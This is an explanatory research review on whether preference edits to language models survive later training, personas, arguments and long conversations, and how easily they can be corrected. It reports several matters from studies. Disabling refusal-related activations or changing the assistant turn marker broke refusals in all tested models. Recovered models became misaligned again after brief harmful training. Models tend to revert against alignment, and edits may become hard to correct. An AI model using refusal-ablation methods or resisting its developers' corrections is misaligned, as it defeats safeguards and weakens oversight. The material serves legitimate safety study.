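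*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) directly compares the effects of two interventions on refusals and values. One changed the marker that introduces the assistant's turn, and the other disabled the part of the model's activations associated with refusal. Either intervention broke refusals in every model tested. Changing the marker barely affected the models' values, and disabling refusal weakened them but did not eliminate them. So the results of Qi and colleagues are a reason to test an edited preference for a carbon tax after later training, but a poor basis for predicting how much of it will remain.

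### Which stage of training sets a model's values

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both stages. At each checkpoint, each model gave five free-text answers to each of 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

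Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' opinions quickly. Training the 3B Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the neutral share of its answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. The share came close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised support for immigration by 15 points and hardly changed the neutral share. These shifts match the training data, in which about 72% of WildChat's answers on immigration were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

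Bhatia and colleagues first ran preference training on two standard datasets and concluded that it caused little or no drift. The chosen and rejected answers in these datasets differed mostly in style and seldom in opinion, so they provided little training signal for changing the models' stances. Some of the reported shifts are larger than the conclusion suggests. On climate change, support rose by 27 points with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, and by 20 points with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method.

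To test the methods with a stronger signal, the researchers generated a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. On immigration, the 3B Llama model's support changed as follows:

- With PPO, it stayed the same after training on supporting answers and fell by only 2 points after training on opposing ones.
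- With DPO, it rose by 53 points after training on supporting answers. Training on opposing answers moved the model only part of the way, and opposition did not become its main position.
- With SimPO, it rose by 15 points after training on supporting answers.

These results depend on the training settings. PPO moved the model further when the KL penalty was weaker. For DPO, Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller β kept the model closer to its starting point. This is the opposite of what the formula for DPO's end point predicts, but it fits Kruzhilov's finding that a small β also weakens the updates.

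The results suggest editing preferences after supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, because that stage could overwrite the edit. They also suggest measuring retention in essays as well as forced choices. Training on a largely neutral collection such as WildChat could make a model's essays neutral again while its answers to "A or B" questions still match the panel. However, Bhatia and colleagues started from base models, which had not yet learned how an assistant answers, so the same data might change a finished chat model less.

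### Training toward the opposite preferences

A harder test is to train the edited model on the panel's votes with the shares reversed, so that 70% for the carbon tax becomes 30%, and measure how much of this data it takes to undo the edit. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that it should take very little, because models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity and derive it from data compression.

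1. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it. A text to which the model gives probability P needs about −log₂ P bits, so one with a probability of 1/8 needs 3 bits. Lowering the training loss therefore shortens the code.
2. A model of limited size can't store everything, so the best code for several datasets together uses a compromise between them. In the paper's theory, the compromise is an average weighted by the size of each dataset.
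3. Pretraining data vastly outweigh alignment data. Suppose that 70% of a million pretraining texts favour a carbon tax, but only 30% of a thousand fine-tuning texts do. The weighted average is 69.96%, almost exactly the pretraining figure.
4. Now a third, even smaller dataset arrives. The theory predicts that the model's fit to each of the older datasets changes in inverse proportion to its size:

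$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \sim |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

Here D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ is the alignment data, and each Δ is the change in KL divergence between the model and the corresponding dataset. If the pretraining data has a million texts and the alignment data has a thousand, the model's fit to the alignment data changes about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

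The argument assumes the model trained on all the data at once, whereas fine-tuning uses only the new data. Taken literally, the averaging in step 3 would have prevented the edit from working at all, yet training on the citizen assembly's votes clearly changed the model's choices. The paper also contradicts its own formula, which subtracts the code length from a constant. A rise should therefore mean better compression, but the text treats it as worse. These problems make the theory more useful as a source of predictions than as proof that alignment is fragile.

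In one experiment, they saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by 0.0002 to 0.096. This fits the theory, but the two directions used different texts, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

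The second experiment is closer to a retention test. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but they lost this tendency faster once the negative training began and ended up more negative than the others. After the initial drop, the decline slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models having come close to their pretraining behaviour. They found the same pattern with safe and unsafe answers. With film reviews, they also found it when they used DPO for the second stage or trained on negative reviews first. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

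If preference edits behave this way, more training on the panel's votes could make an edit look stronger but also make it easier to reverse. The film-review result may have another explanation, though, because thousands of positive reviews also teach a model how film reviews are written, which could help it learn from negative ones. To separate the two explanations in preference fine-tuning, a tester can train copies of a model on different numbers of panel votes, then add questions with the model's original preferences as the target so that every copy gets the same total number of forced choices. If the copies trained on more panel votes still reverse faster, practice with the format can't be the reason.

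### How quickly a lost preference returns

A model can retain an edit that no longer shows in its answers. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites studies in which language models recovered lost abilities after a change of prompt or training on a few old examples. A tester should therefore first repeat the questions in the wording used during the edit. If the panel's preferences are still missing, the tester should train the model on the panel's votes again and time how long the preferences take to return.

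Suppose later training has brought both the edited model and the control copy to 73% agreement. The edited model then needs 40 training steps to reach 85%, and the control needs 100. The saving is

$$1-\frac{40}{100} = 0.6$$

so the edited model relearns the preferences with 60% fewer steps, although the two models looked the same beforehand. The control has practised the same question format, so format alone can't explain the saving.

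*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar test with positive and negative film reviews. The experimenters trained a model on one kind of review, then moved it away from that kind and chose checkpoints whose scores had returned close to the original model's. When they trained these checkpoints on the first kind again, the models adapted faster the longer the first round of training had lasted. The paper also reports that models that had recovered from emergent misalignment became broadly misaligned again after a few steps of harmful training.

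The saving can be much smaller. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) studied single facts and found that having learned a fact before saved about 0.7 steps in relearning it, while new facts in a separate set took a median of roughly four steps to learn. The saving did not shrink as the model's answers got worse, so current accuracy is a poor guide to how easily the model will relearn a fact.

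Later training can also make relearning harder. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks learned an artificial grammar and then trained on sequences that left out some of its rules. The longer this second training lasted, the more steps the networks needed to recover the rules. For the lowest level of the grammar, recovery took longer than learning from scratch, because retraining first had to undo the suppression. A preference may therefore return sooner if unrelated training has displaced it than if opposite votes have suppressed it.

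### Roles, arguments and long conversations

Prompts can test a fine-tuned change without altering the weights. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning, system prompts and activation steering as ways to give a model a character. They used 11 characters, such as sarcastic, loving and poetic, and three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning began with DPO, which trained the model to answer like a larger model playing the character. The model wrote 12,000 reflections on itself and conversations with itself, and was then trained on them.

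To test whether the characters would last, the researchers took 500 ordinary requests and added instructions to drop any role-play. A classifier then tried to identify the model's character from each answer. Models given a character by a system prompt often went back to answering as the usual helpful assistant. Steering held up well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and fine-tuning was the most reliable on average. Steered answers were also sometimes exaggerated or incoherent.

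In another test, the original model answered first and the fine-tuned model continued after the request "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how recognizable the character was.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The self-written texts clearly helped the model keep the character in a conversation that had begun without it. The result may not carry over to preferences, because a view on carbon taxes appears only when the subject comes up, while sarcasm appears in almost every sentence. The classifier also measured tone, which a model can keep while changing its opinion. A test of edited preferences should use the same instructions and score the model's choices.

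*Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that edited models tended to return to their original opinions when challenged with arguments. Some gave evidence against the opinion they had been edited to hold, which suggests that the edit had changed the conclusion but not the reasons behind it.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) offers a good design for such tests, although it studied beliefs rather than preferences. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents that presented a false claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web texts. They then told the model that its training had included something false, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The trained models kept most of the claims, except some that contradicted basic knowledge, while models given a claim only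 in a prompt often gave it up.

Unlike a belief, a preference may have no fact that settles it, and a good argument can be a legitimate reason to change it. The tester should therefore give both the edited model and the control copy equally strong arguments for and against the panel's position. If both models move equally far in both directions, the edit is no weaker than the model's other preferences. If the edited model shifts only in response to arguments for its old position, the edit is shallow.

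Long conversations can also move a model away from its usual character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activations. They took the difference between each model's average activation as the default assistant and its average in the roles, and used this direction to measure how assistant-like the model was. Simulated users held conversations of up to 15 turns with each model. The models stayed assistant-like when helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI.

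The model's position depended largely on the content of the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation, so the number of turns mattered less than it might seem. The latest message explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from one answer to the next. Requests for a clearly defined task kept models close to the assistant persona. A forced-choice question is such a request, so asking one at the end of an emotional conversation might bring the model back to that persona and hide the drift. The tester should also raise the policy in the style of the conversation, for example by having the user worry about heating bills before asking about a carbon tax.

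Lu, Gallagher and colleagues also found a way to limit the drift. Whenever a model's activation h falls below a chosen value τ along the assistant direction v, they raise it to that value:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Applying this limit to several layers at once cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four tests of ability. The researchers did not measure preferences between outcomes, but the method could help explain why an edit fails. If the panel's preferences disappear in a long conversation and return when the limit is applied, the edit probably depends on the model's default character.

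The same before-and-after comparison is needed across languages. A tester can train the model on English votes and then ask the test questions in Spanish or Hindi. The control copy's answers to the same questions show how much translation alone changes the results.

### Evidence on edited utilities

There appears to be no published test of how long edited utilities last. Mazeika and colleagues report the citizen-assembly model's agreement right after utility control, not after later training or under a persona. The evidence on refusals, opinions, characters and beliefs is mixed and gives no basis for estimating whether that model would keep 20% or 90% of the change.

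The missing experiment would take fairly little compute for an 8B model. It needs the edited model, the control copy, and three rounds of later training: on mathematics, on general conversations and on reversed votes. Measuring both models after each round, with and without personas, and then retraining them on the assembly's votes would show how much of the change remains and how quickly it can be relearned. Work on misalignment has found that general solutions are stable, so a general rule might last longer than scores for individual outcomes. Comparing the results for trained and held-out outcomes would show whether it does.

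### Durability and correction

A developer wants the model to keep the panel's preferences through a round of mathematics training, but also needs to be able to change them later. The panel may meet again in two years and reverse its vote on the carbon tax, or the developer may discover that the simulated citizens were a poor sample.

Durability and ease of correction need separate measurements. Durability can be measured by how much of the edit remains after unrelated training. For correction, the tester can count how many votes from a new panel the edited model needs to reach a given level of agreement with that panel, and compare this with the control copy. If the control needs 2,000 votes and the edited model 2,400, the old edit is only a small obstacle. If the edited model needs 20,000, it has become hard to correct. The training method also affects both properties. In the experiments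 of Bhatia and colleagues, PPO with its usual penalty barely moved opinions set by earlier training. This would protect a good edit but could make PPO ineffective for correcting a bad one.

Some evidence suggests that a model can resist harmful pressure and still respond to helpful instructions. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) trained a model on beneficial traits and compared it with a baseline under two medical personas.

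| Prompt | Baseline | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful persona | about 0.14 | about 0.34 |
| Helpful persona | 0.483 | about 0.55 |

The harmful persona lowered the trained model's score about half as much as the baseline's, while the helpful one raised both by about 0.09. Under the harmful persona, the trained model's advantage grew from 0.06 to about 0.19, so the retained share of an advantage can exceed 100%. However, the personas differ in whether they are good or bad, and neither has more authority than the other to change the model. A preference about interest rates has no obviously harmful side, so a model would need some other way to tell a legitimate correction from an attack.

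A correction also needs its own relearning test. After training the model on the new panel's votes, the tester can train it on a few dozen of the old votes and do the same with a copy that never learned the old preferences. If the corrected model picks up the old ranking much faster than the copy, the correction has hidden that ranking without removing it, and later data that resemble the old votes could bring it back.
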